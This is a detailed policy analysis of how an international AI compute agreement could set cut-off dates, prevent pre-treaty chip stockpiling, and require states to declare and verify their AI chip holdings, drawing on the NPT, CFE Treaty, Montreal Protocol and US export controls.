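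An agreement can take a long time to enter into force after it is signed. The NPT took 20 months, from July 1968 to March 1970, by the dates in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). It needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states. If an AI agreement took as long and the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.6 times a year, the stock would be about five times as large when the agreement took effect, and about four-fifths of those chips would have been made after governments signed it.

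An invented timeline shows what a state could gain. Two rival governments announce talks in month 0, sign an agreement in month 12 and bring it into force in month 32. The agreement lets each state keep the chips it had on the cut-off date and add no more. One state has 2 million H100-equivalents in month 0. It normally adds 100,000 a month, but can add 250,000 if it starts rushing on the day of the announcement. The last column counts how many 10^27 FLOP training runs it could complete one after another between the announcement and the cut-off, if each run takes 46 days on a site with 500,000 H100-equivalents.

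| Cut-off date | Chips kept without a rush | Chips kept after a rush | Gain from rushing | Large training runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month −6, before the announcement | 1.4 million | 1.4 million | none | 0 |
| Month 0, announcement | 2 million | 2 million | none | 0 |
| Month 12, signature | 3.2 million | 5 million | 1.8 million | 7 |
| Month 32, entry into force | 5.2 million | 10 million | 4.8 million | 21 |

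Moving the cut-off date from entry into force to signature removes more than half of the gain from a rush, and moving it to the announcement removes all of it if nobody expected the announcement. Setting the date six months earlier also protects against leaks, but 600,000 chips that the state bought in good faith would then count as new, and it would have to give them up. If the rival rushes equally hard, neither gains on the other, and both enter the agreement with far more computing power than they would otherwise have had.

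The United States and China, the two largest holders of AI chips, would probably want different cut-off dates. American companies' share of the world's chips has been rising, so if that continues, a later date would favour the United States. An earlier date would be better for China, unless it expected its own factories to catch up soon. Each side can present its preferred date as neutral. That is a reason to settle the date before the detailed text, while neither side can be sure how its purchases will turn out.

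### The NPT's backdated line

The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, 18 months before the treaty opened for signature. The idea of such a treaty was already public by then, since the United States had proposed a first draft in August 1965 and the Soviet Union had proposed its own a month later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev 1999), a history by a Soviet diplomat, dates the decisive negotiations from September 1966 to June 1968, so the cut-off fell about four months into them. The two governments presented their joint draft on 24 August 1967, according to a diplomatic cable held by the National Security Archive. Other governments could therefore read an agreed text only after the cut-off, when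 a test could no longer change their status.

India had the most to lose from this cut-off, since China had tested in 1964 and qualified. Kumar, an Indian scholar, asks why India did not test before 1967, and whether its leaders misjudged what the treaty would mean for them. But the date probably did not decide India's response to the treaty. Indian government papers discussed in *NPT@50*, from the New Delhi defence think tank IDSA, suggest that India rejected the treaty largely to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons.

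The cut-off date has also proved very hard to change. Outlook India notes that recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state would require an amendment. Under the treaty text published by UNODA, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. This has helped the treaty, because a state that tests late cannot expect to gain recognition by waiting. A fixed date would have the same advantage in an AI agreement, but also the same drawback, because a government that came late to AI could not negotiate an exemption.

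The backdated 1967 cut-off worked partly because a nuclear test is a public event and only five states had carried one out. Chips have serial numbers and sales records, so drafters could also sort them by date with some effort. Models are harder to sort this way because their age is difficult to prove.

### Soviet tanks east of the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) shows what states can do when they know a treaty's terms before signing it. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated it in 1989 and 1990 to limit tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks in that area and had to destroy or convert most of the excess. The limits did not apply to weapons east of the Urals.

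Before the 22 states signed on 19 November 1990, the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of the treaty area, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*. The treaty then required the whole eastern alliance to eliminate 34,665 pieces, so the Soviet Union had moved more than one and a half times that number. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the proposals at the start of the talks would have cut the Warsaw Pact's conventional weapons in Europe by about 60%. The final treaty required the eastern states to eliminate about 31% of what they declared. Other changes during the talks may explain part of that drop.

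Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet removals the day before signing, when delegates exchanged data in Vienna. American officials told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items lower than expected. Soviet diplomats replied that their army had been withdrawing from Central Europe anyway, that it had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks, and that it had sent another 8,000 to Asia or to depots beyond the Urals. They also said they had given notice, and the Federation of American Scientists confirms that the Soviet foreign minister had listed the removals in a letter to Washington five weeks earlier. Some of the movement was therefore an ordinary withdrawal, and none of it broke the treaty, which had not yet been signed.

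The Soviet Union also relabelled equipment it left in the area. It assigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence units, then argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. The number of Soviet units and sites open to inspection fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. The Los Angeles Times noted the day after signature that the relocation had reduced inspections as well as the cuts the Soviet Union had to make.

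Some Americans wanted to hold out for better terms. *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged Bush not to sign without a Soviet promise to destroy the equipment. He signed anyway, and the dispute held up ratification until June 1991, when Moscow made two pledges. It accepted legally binding limits on the relabelled naval and coastal units and promised to make up the cuts they had avoided. It also promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the pieces it had sent east. The second pledge covered only a quarter of what had left and was politically but not legally binding. Western governments could check it only by satellite, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia later moved the deadline to 2000.

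For chips, the equivalent of moving tanks over the Urals would be shipping them to a country outside the agreement. The MIRI draft registers only clusters within a party's jurisdiction, and it restricts exports to non-members only once it enters into force. An American or Chinese company could therefore send chips to a friendly non-member during ratification and rent them back. The draft also forbids parties to split up clusters to get below the 16-chip limit, but that ban would start too late to prevent splitting beforehand. A drafter could close both gaps by making each state responsible for chips that its companies owned on the cut-off date, wherever those chips are now.

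### Baseline years for ozone and refrigerants

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987. It measured its first cuts against each country's production and consumption in 1986, so no company could raise its allowance by making more. The negotiators allowed an exception for unfinished factories, which mattered mainly to the Soviet Union. A state could add a new factory's output to its 1986 figure if work or contracts had begun before the signing date, if national legislation had provided for the plant before 1987, and if the state finished it by the end of 1990. The exception also capped consumption per person.

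The protocol's Kigali Amendment, adopted in October 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. Most rich countries took 2011 to 2013 as their baseline. China and most developing countries took 2020 to 2022, and a smaller group including India and Pakistan took 2024 to 2026, because their use was still growing and they would not accept a ceiling based on their low past consumption. The negotiators weakened the incentive to increase use during the baseline years by averaging three years and adding a fixed amount based on each country's earlier use of an older refrigerant.

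Chinese companies appear to have raised output during the baseline years because they expected the government to divide national quotas according to what each had sold between 2020 and 2022. Accounts from the Chinese refrigerant industry describe a fight for quota in those years, with companies building new factories and often selling below cost. Prices rose steeply after the quotas began in 2024. Demand for air conditioners was also growing and the pandemic disrupted sales, so the size of the effect on China's national baseline is uncertain. India's baseline period runs to the end of 2026, and its producers have the same incentive.

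Averaging would work poorly for AI chips because the stock grows so fast. At 2.6-fold growth per year, the average of the last three year-end totals is only about half the latest one. States would have to give up about half their chips, or the drafters would have to multiply the average by a negotiated factor, which states would then dispute instead of the date.

### Chip purchases before export controls

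American export controls have already given Chinese companies several deadlines of this kind. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has repeatedly tightened the rules since. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly out of fear of new controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year of some 100,000 A800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules. The other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. Washington announced a ban on the A800 on 17 October, and six days later told Nvidia that it applied at once instead of after the usual 30 days, so most of the 2024 orders came too late to be filled.

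The same thing happened with the H20, Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of them in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell them. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter ending that month, and another $2.5 billion that it could not ship. DeepSeek's success had also increased demand, so the $16 billion in orders may not all have been stockpiling. Still, Nvidia shipped far fewer chips than customers ordered, which is why a cut-off that counts delivered chips is much harder to beat than one that counts contracts.

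Companies can also stockpile parts. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, comes almost entirely from three companies, two South Korean and one American. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling it from Samsung because they expected export controls, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. The United States announced the controls on 2 December. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated that Huawei had obtained 13 million stacks from Samsung before the controls, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips.

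At about 80% of an H100 each, those chips would add up to roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Chinese companies were estimated to own at the end of 2025. The SemiAnalysis figure is one firm's estimate, and Huawei would still need processors to go with the memory. Memory stored in a warehouse would not appear in the MIRI draft's register, which covers clusters. If the cut-off applied only to finished chips, a state could assemble new ones from old parts and claim that it was using up supplies.

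Companies made these purchases in response to a rival government's rules, which they could only guess at. A treaty would give them more warning, because governments negotiate for months and parliaments debate in public.

### Five ways to limit the rush

The simplest way to prevent a rush is to set the cut-off date in the past, as the NPT did. But if the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, a cut-off one year before signature would class about 60% of the chips that existed at signature as new. Their owners, having bought them lawfully, would demand compensation or an exemption, and exempting most of the stock would defeat the purpose of backdating. If governments came to expect backdating, they would also start buying at the first rumour of talks.

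Negotiators can instead ask each state to pledge, when it signs or even when talks begin, that it will not start training runs above the future ceiling or speed up its chip purchases. This kind of pledge can work without ratification. The United States never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but both it and the Soviet Union said they would respect its limits and largely did so until 1986. Each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but training runs are much harder to see. A government's pledge also does not bind private companies unless the government passes a law.

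Some checking is possible before inspectors have any rights. Scher and colleagues want national authorities to track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, and intelligence agencies to estimate what other countries hold. They suggest that governments voluntarily disclose their largest sites. Companies could install cameras and other monitoring equipment early. This would help establish a baseline for very large sites, but wouldn't show what their chips were computing.

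International law already contains a weak standstill rule. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. China is a party to the convention. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although it accepts much of the convention as customary law.

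Article 18 would be hard to use against a chip rush. Buying chips would not obviously defeat the purpose of an agreement that lets members own them, though a very large training run begun the week after signature probably would. The duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose begins only at signature, so it would not have covered the equipment that the Soviet Union moved across the Urals before signing. A state can also end the duty by letter, as the United States did in 2002 when it told the United Nations that it would not join the International Criminal Court. Drafters could make the article more useful by listing in the treaty the acts that would defeat its purpose.

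States can also apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, under Article 25 of the same convention. The CFE states did this from July 1992, almost four months before their treaty took effect, and the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade ran provisionally for 47 years. If the ban on large training runs applied from the day of signature, it would cover the 20 months of ratification, when a rush could otherwise happen. Domestic law is the main difficulty, because an American president probably could not forbid private companies to train models, or admit foreign inspectors to their buildings, under a treaty that the Senate had not approved. A state can also stop provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join.

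As a fifth remedy, the countries that make advanced chips and memory could limit deliveries to each signatory during ratification to its monthly average over the year before talks began. In the invented timeline, the smaller state would receive 2 million H100-equivalents between signature and entry into force, instead of the 5 million it would have received in a rush. Few companies make the essential parts, so officials could enforce the limit from sales records. It would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands before the agreement exists, and it would not cover chips that China makes itself. China would also object that its average reflects years of American export controls. Chipmakers could store the extra chips under joint seal, which would cost them less than halting production because they could sell the chips once the agreement was in force.

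A cut-off date at signature combined with delivery caps seems the most practical choice for chips, because it exempts purchases made before the text was final and covers the longest part of the wait before entry into force. The standstill for models should start earlier, when talks begin, because a developer with a large site can finish a training run in weeks. Even the 60 days that Miotti allows between the second ratification and entry into force would be long enough for the 46-day run in the timeline.

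### Training runs still under way

On any date the drafters choose, some developers will be partway through a large training run. During training they regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault. Each checkpoint is a working model, and one saved late in a run may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A developer who stops early can still post-train its latest checkpoint and sell access to it.

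Letting developers finish runs already under way would waste the least money. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known one, takes about 280 million chip-hours on H100s at half speed, or more than $500 million at $2 an hour. But a right to finish would reward developers who start runs just before the cut-off date, and a developer could declare a far larger run than it had planned. The Montreal Protocol's rule for unfinished factories suggests suitable conditions. The run must have started before signature, appear in a plan the developer had already filed, and end by a fixed day without exceeding the FLOP in that plan. Inspectors would need access to the site during the run, which they may not have before the agreement enters into force.

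Deleting the checkpoint would remove the advantage entirely only if no copy survived, which inspectors could not confirm. A developer that complied would lose hundreds of millions of dollars, while one that secretly kept a copy would lose almost nothing. A developer facing deletion would also have a strong reason to finish training before the deadline, perhaps by cutting short its safety tests.

The MIRI draft comes closest to freezing. A party that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and the developer can resume only if the agreement's technical body approves. The draft does not require anyone to delete the checkpoint. Its definitions treat any training on a model created before entry into force as post-training, which is allowed up to 10^23 FLOP, but leave unclear whether a half-trained model counts as created. A developer could therefore call its latest checkpoint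 finished the night before entry into force and continue training the next day. The extra training would be only one five-thousandth of a 5×10^26 FLOP run, so the checkpoint matters far more than this loophole.

Drafters could avoid disputes over which models are finished by counting every set of weights that exists on the cut-off date as an existing model, whatever stage its training has reached. Every later training step would count against the post-training limit. A developer whose run was 90% complete would then keep most of the run's value and have much less reason to rush the last 10%, though it would still gain from having started sooner or used more chips. States would also have to be able to stop a run on the cut-off date. Miotti proposes that they test this ability regularly with drills in which they detect a run and halt it before or just after it crosses the ceiling.

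## Declaring the chips already in use

After governments agree on a cut-off date, each must declare which chips it held on that day. Inspectors need this declaration before they can do much else, because they cannot tell that a chip has left a building without a record that it was there.

Article V of the MIRI draft requires each party, within 120 days of entry into force, to find every "covered chip cluster" in its jurisdiction, bring it into a facility that inspectors can visit, and send a register to the agreement's technical body. A covered cluster is any group of AI chips with more computing power, or more memory, than 16 H100s. The party must then update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body must approve each move.

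### What each entry has to hold

Declarations under the draft would cover the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects that join chips into one machine. They wouldn't cover who owns or rents the chips, when they were made or what condition they are in. Inspectors would probably need all of that too.

| Field | In the MIRI draft? | What an inspector would use it for |
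|---|---|---|
| Type and quantity | Yes | Adding up computing power in H100-equivalents |
| Serial number | Yes, where one exists | Matching a chip to its maker's sales records |
| Location | Yes | Planning visits |
| Interconnect | Yes | Judging whether a site could train a large model or only run one |
| Owner, operator and main tenant | No | Knowing whom to question and which state answers for the chips |
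| Date of manufacture | No | Deciding whether a chip counts as existing or new |
| Condition (installed, stored, in transit, broken) | No | Knowing where to look, and why a listed chip draws no power |

Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so two sites with the same number of chips can pose very different risks depending on their interconnects.

Drafters also have to choose which unit to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip sits on a circuit board with its memory, several boards make a server, racks of servers make a cluster, and a data centre houses one or more clusters. A register of servers would be short, but a holder could take the boards out and leave the listed cases in place. A register of boards would have tens of millions of entries, which is still a small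 database. Data-centre software can usually read the identifiers of running chips, so the slow part would be checking boxed and broken chips by hand.

Future chips could be easier to declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes unique identifiers and a registry that follows each chip from factory to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Existing chips have only the identifiers their makers gave them.

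### Who reports, and the awkward cases

Chip owners would report to their own government, which would pass the information to the technical body. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar registry, in which owners or data-centre operators list their chips with a central regulator and every sale updates the entry. The paper rates this as highly feasible in less than a year, but that could be up to three times as long as Article V allows.

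Al Ramiah and colleagues would require chipmakers and their suppliers to report production, specifications and sales to an international body. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that resellers report too. Makers' records work well for chips that have not yet left the factory. For chips already in use, they show the first buyer, who may have resold the chips years ago. Current holders therefore have to report what they have, and the makers' records can be used to check those reports.

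Drafters also have to decide which processors count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) excludes consumer graphics cards and leaves open whether people could use them to break an agreement. The MIRI draft adds up computing power instead of drawing a sharp line between processors, and its definition of AI chips may include hardware that owners can repurpose. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, does about a third as much AI arithmetic as an H100. An internet café with 50 RTX 4090s would exceed the draft's threshold unless an annex exempted gaming cards.

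Shared buildings raise a similar problem. In one of the draft's examples, three servers with eight H100s each in the same building form a covered cluster, and the text doesn't require them to have the same owner. A commercial data centre that houses two such servers for each of a dozen customers would have to declare all 24, although customers who kept their two servers at their own offices wouldn't have to declare anything. The building's operator is the obvious party to report them.

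Stored chips appear to be covered, because the definition includes chips that are "physically co-located", whether or not they are plugged in. A warehouse with 17 boxed H100s would count.

**Chips in transit** are harder to declare. The draft requires the sending and receiving states to agree on route, custody and receipt for international shipments, but a container that left port before the agreement took effect would have had no such plan. The sending state could list the chips until the receiving state confirms delivery, so that they are always on at least one register. Read strictly, the 14-day notice rule would also halt all chip shipments for the agreement's first two weeks, unless states gave notice early.

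**Chips rented abroad** belong on the register of the state where they are located. *Remote Access Security Act*, a post by the data-centre services company Introl, reports that the Chinese firm INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Under Article V, Indonesia would list these chips if it were a party, China would not, and the entry wouldn't mention INF Tech. Adding the main tenant to each entry would let inspectors see how much computing power a country's companies use, as well as how much the country hosts.

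The draft does not exempt military chips from the register. It allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign staff at sensitive sites, but these allowances concern how inspectors check the chips' use. Scher and colleagues recognise that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and that special treatment could make the agreement look unfair. A government that would not reveal a site's address might still agree to declare how many chips it has there.

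**Broken chips** count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts from them without permission. This stops a state from writing off chips and repairing them later, but it also creates paperwork. If 5% of chips failed each year, a site with 100,000 would send out about 14 a day, and each would need 14 days' notice. Drafters could let operators hold failed chips on site and ship them in monthly batches. They would also need a rule for chips that owners threw away before the agreement, which appear in sales records but have no destruction certificate.

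### Why the line is at 16 chips

The threshold is based on how long a small cluster would take to complete a forbidden training run. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer gets 50% of the 8-bit speed in practice, or about 10^15 operations per second per chip. Sixteen chips would then do about 1.6×10^16 per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval and monitoring, in 7.3 days, and the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in almost exactly two years.

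The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer can't make a run look smaller by using less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, so most small clusters would take longer than estimated. Sixteen undeclared chips could still do about 5×10^23 FLOP in a year unmonitored, which is half the ceiling. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think models of that size probably pose little risk with current methods, and because very few private individuals own 16 H100s.

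The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to the memory of 16 H100s, is meant to keep people from joining many small clusters over the internet to train one model. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the limit. The version of the definition on the If Anyone Builds It website has no memory limit, so a holder could keep 16 H200s undeclared under that version.

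Scher and colleagues expect that the threshold might have to fall to 8, the limit described as clearly safe in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A cluster of eight would need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. The main reason to lower the threshold is algorithmic progress, since about eight months of it would cancel out the difference between 16 and 8. Their draft also bans the research behind that progress, so the threshold could stay at 16 for as long as the ban works.

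Lowering the threshold would add many small holders but few chips. Companies usually buy H100s in servers of eight, so the smallest owner with more than 16 H100s has three servers, and the smallest with more than 8 has two. Owners of faster chips would reach the threshold with fewer of them. Seven of Google's TPUv7s exceed 16 H100-equivalents, and four exceed 8.

Nobody has counted the world's small clusters, so the effect of lowering the threshold from 16 chips to 8 can only be estimated. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters greatly outnumber large ones. In a simple version, twice as many clusters exceed 8 chips as exceed 16, and each doubling of size accounts for an equal share of all chips. Since there are about 16 doublings between 16 chips and a million, halving the threshold would double the number of entries but add only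 about 6% more chips. Much of the extra inspection work would be in university departments and small companies, where Scher and colleagues already expect clusters to be hard to find.

### The order of work

The draft's appendix would have authorities register the largest clusters first, because they can break the limit fastest and are the easiest to find. On day 1, authorities register every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents and send staff to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. They finish registering clusters above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest, down to 16, by the end of the second year.

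| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For size thresholds of 10,000 chips and below, each deadline falls just before a cluster at the threshold could finish a run at the ceiling. Clusters slightly below a threshold have more time. One with 9,000 H100-equivalents would need 1.3 days for 10^24 FLOP but could stay off the register until day 10, long enough for a run more than seven times the ceiling. A cluster of 900 could also exceed the ceiling by that much if authorities didn't reach it until day 100. To use this gap, an owner would probably need to have the run ready in advance.

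Scher and colleagues expect this order to bring most chips onto the register within days. They base this on a distribution they fitted to the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset, which covers a minority of world capacity and leans toward large, well-known systems. If mid-sized sites hold more chips than the data suggest, the early deadlines would cover fewer chips. The If Anyone Builds It website proposes a slower schedule of 10 days for sites with more than 100,000 chips and another 30 for those with more than 10,000. It also warns that any staged approach gives states more time to hide chips.

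The appendix conflicts with the treaty text. Article V's 120-day deadline applies to every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100. A government that followed the appendix would be in breach from day 121, as would nearly every other party. Any party that wanted to leave or to accuse a rival could then cite a violation. The appendix also contradicts itself. Its summary tables schedule the smallest clusters for the second year, but under its description of day 100, owners should already have reported all covered clusters.

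Separate deadlines for reporting, checking and moving would resolve the conflict. Owners could report every covered cluster by day 100, and the state could pass on the full list by day 120, marking entries that nobody has yet visited. The state would then have until the end of the second year to check and move the small clusters. If authorities found a cluster its owner had not reported, the state would correct the register without penalty, provided it had not helped to hide the chips.

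The 90-day updates have a similar weakness. At the recent pace of sales, the world's stock of chips would grow by about 27% in 90 days, so just before each update the register would be missing about a fifth of existing chips. The transfer notices have to cover those chips, and the technical body would have to process a notice for every delivery in the world.

### How earlier treaties timed their declarations

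The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, gave each state 30 days to declare its production facilities and its chemical weapons, with their locations and quantities. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production facilities. The short deadline was reasonable because armies knew where their own weapons were. States also had to declare civilian chemical plants, and the United States did this about three years late. Only in October 1998 did Congress pass the law requiring companies to report, and the government delivered its industry declaration in 2000. Almost all AI chips belong to private companies, so an AI agreement would face the same delay unless legislatures passed reporting laws before it entered into force.

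The American and Soviet governments settled their figures before they signed START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range nuclear weapons. They attached a memorandum that listed missiles, bombers and warheads by site, and updated it every six months once the treaty was in force. A separate classified agreement covered coordinates and site diagrams. Mobile missiles had unique identifiers, much like serial numbers on chips. But the two countries had fewer than 5,000 deployed missiles and bombers between them, all owned by the two governments. An AI agreement could copy this exchange of figures before signing for its largest data centres, where each side can compare the other's figures with satellite images, but not for thousands of small owners.

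### Keeping the register secret

A full register would reveal a company's computing power to its competitors and the address of every large data centre to hostile governments. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body must protect commercial and state secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French or Indian company's chip list would therefore go to both governments, while France and India would have no matching right to see American or Chinese lists.

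The United States and China would each learn where the other's chips are. This is partly intended, because Scher and colleagues want chips in known places, where they are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable. Third countries would benefit less. Drafters could protect them better by publishing only national totals and letting inspectors see full entries on site.

A state could also deposit its register in encrypted form and decrypt individual entries when inspectors choose them. Researchers at Princeton have proposed this for nuclear warheads. Because the state commits to the whole list at the start, it can't change an entry later without detection. The inspectors never hold a complete map of the chips.

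China may hold several hundred thousand smuggled chips. Their owners would have good reason not to declare them, because Nvidia and American prosecutors could use serial numbers on the Chinese register to identify the distributors that diverted the chips. To get these chips declared, governments would probably have to promise not to use the register to enforce past export controls. The US Congress, which has spent years trying to stop the smuggling, would find that hard to accept.

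### Owners and payment

Most chips would stay where they are. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become monitored facilities if their operators install cameras, seals and other security equipment. Private owners would keep their property. The appendix requires clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move into a manageable number of secure sites, where owners would use their chips remotely. It doesn't set a general rule for clusters between these sizes, which presumably stay if inspectors can secure the building.

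Scher and colleagues consider remote use a mild burden, because cloud customers already work that way. But many owners of small clusters bought their own chips to avoid using the cloud. A hospital may have to keep patient records on its premises, and a laboratory may need chips next to its instruments. These owners would need exemptions with some form of local monitoring, or help to change how they work.

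Compensation appears only in the appendix, as something governments may offer. They could buy the chips outright, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility and subsidise the electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for secret use.

Paying for the move would cost far less than buying the chips. At 2025 prices, 100 H100s cost about $3.1 million. If a move took them offline for two weeks, the owner would lose about $67,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, or 2% of the chips' value. Transport and rent would add to that. If a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in clusters that had to move, buying them would cost about $60 billion.

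In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could use this power to centralise chips. A court might not treat a forced relocation of chips as a taking if the owner keeps the title and remote access, in which case the government would owe nothing. Congress could resolve this by requiring payment in the law that creates the reporting duty. Small owners, who would be the hardest to trace, are also more likely to come forward if they expect to be paid.

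### What governments already record

The United States briefly had a similar reporting duty. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any computing cluster above 10^20 operations per second, with its location and total computing power. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times the MIRI draft's threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

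American officials hold export licence files for some chips sold abroad. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China case by case, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. In March it drafted a rule that would require American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, though the rule might change substantially or never take effect, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that buyers under such a system would disclose sensitive commercial information and get little disclosure from Washington in return. Beijing could raise the same objection to a chip register that only one side had to fill in.

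The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by requiring exported chips to have some way of showing whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the options for detecting diversion are inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. Nvidia's trade association said the mandates might be infeasible, but a congressman who sponsors the bill said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could comply.

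One of those options is close to an inventory. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, mentions "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's site. Rehman points out that owners could move chips away before an expected visit. The Commerce Department could also choose another option and never order an inventory. More importantly, the duty covers only chips exported to or moved within foreign countries, and the bill excludes consumer hardware, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Since most AI chips are in the United States, the bill would leave most of the existing stock unlisted even if it passed and worked perfectly.

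Other measures cover buildings and provide little information about the chips inside them. Since 2024, the European Union has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use. A US Senate bill, S.5054, would impose disclosure requirements on data centres, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Nvidia probably has the most complete list of existing chips because it knows what it sold and to whom, and it also offers customers an optional service that tracks where their chips are, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner.

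## Checking that no chips were left out

Inspectors check a state's declaration for both correctness (the listed chips are where the state says they are) and completeness (the state left nothing off), because an accurate list can still omit an important site.

It is fairly easy to test whether a register's entries are correct, because the register lists where each chip is. If 1% of the entries are false and inspectors check n entries at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^n, or 95% for 300 checks. The length of the register barely affects this chance, so 300 checks work about as well for 20 million chips as for 20,000.

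No list exists of undeclared chips. One estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* is that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres with more than 0.1 megawatts of power, enough for about 100 H100s. If a state had hidden one site among 30,000, inspectors who visited 300 at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. The site might also be in a building that nobody counts as a data centre. Inspectors do better when they can check the declaration against independent evidence. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked this way for decades, with very uneven results.

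### South Africa, North Korea and Syria

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its inventory of nuclear material that October. Since the 1970s it had run a pilot enrichment plant that no inspector had seen. The IAEA's team used the amounts of uranium that went in and waste that came out to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. At first the result did not match the inventory. South Africa then gave inspectors the plant's daily operating records and let them talk to former staff and visit places it had not listed.

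In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each had held about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA reviewed the records again and concluded that year that the amount of uranium the enrichment plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. Checking the history of this one small plant had taken about two years, even with the government's help.

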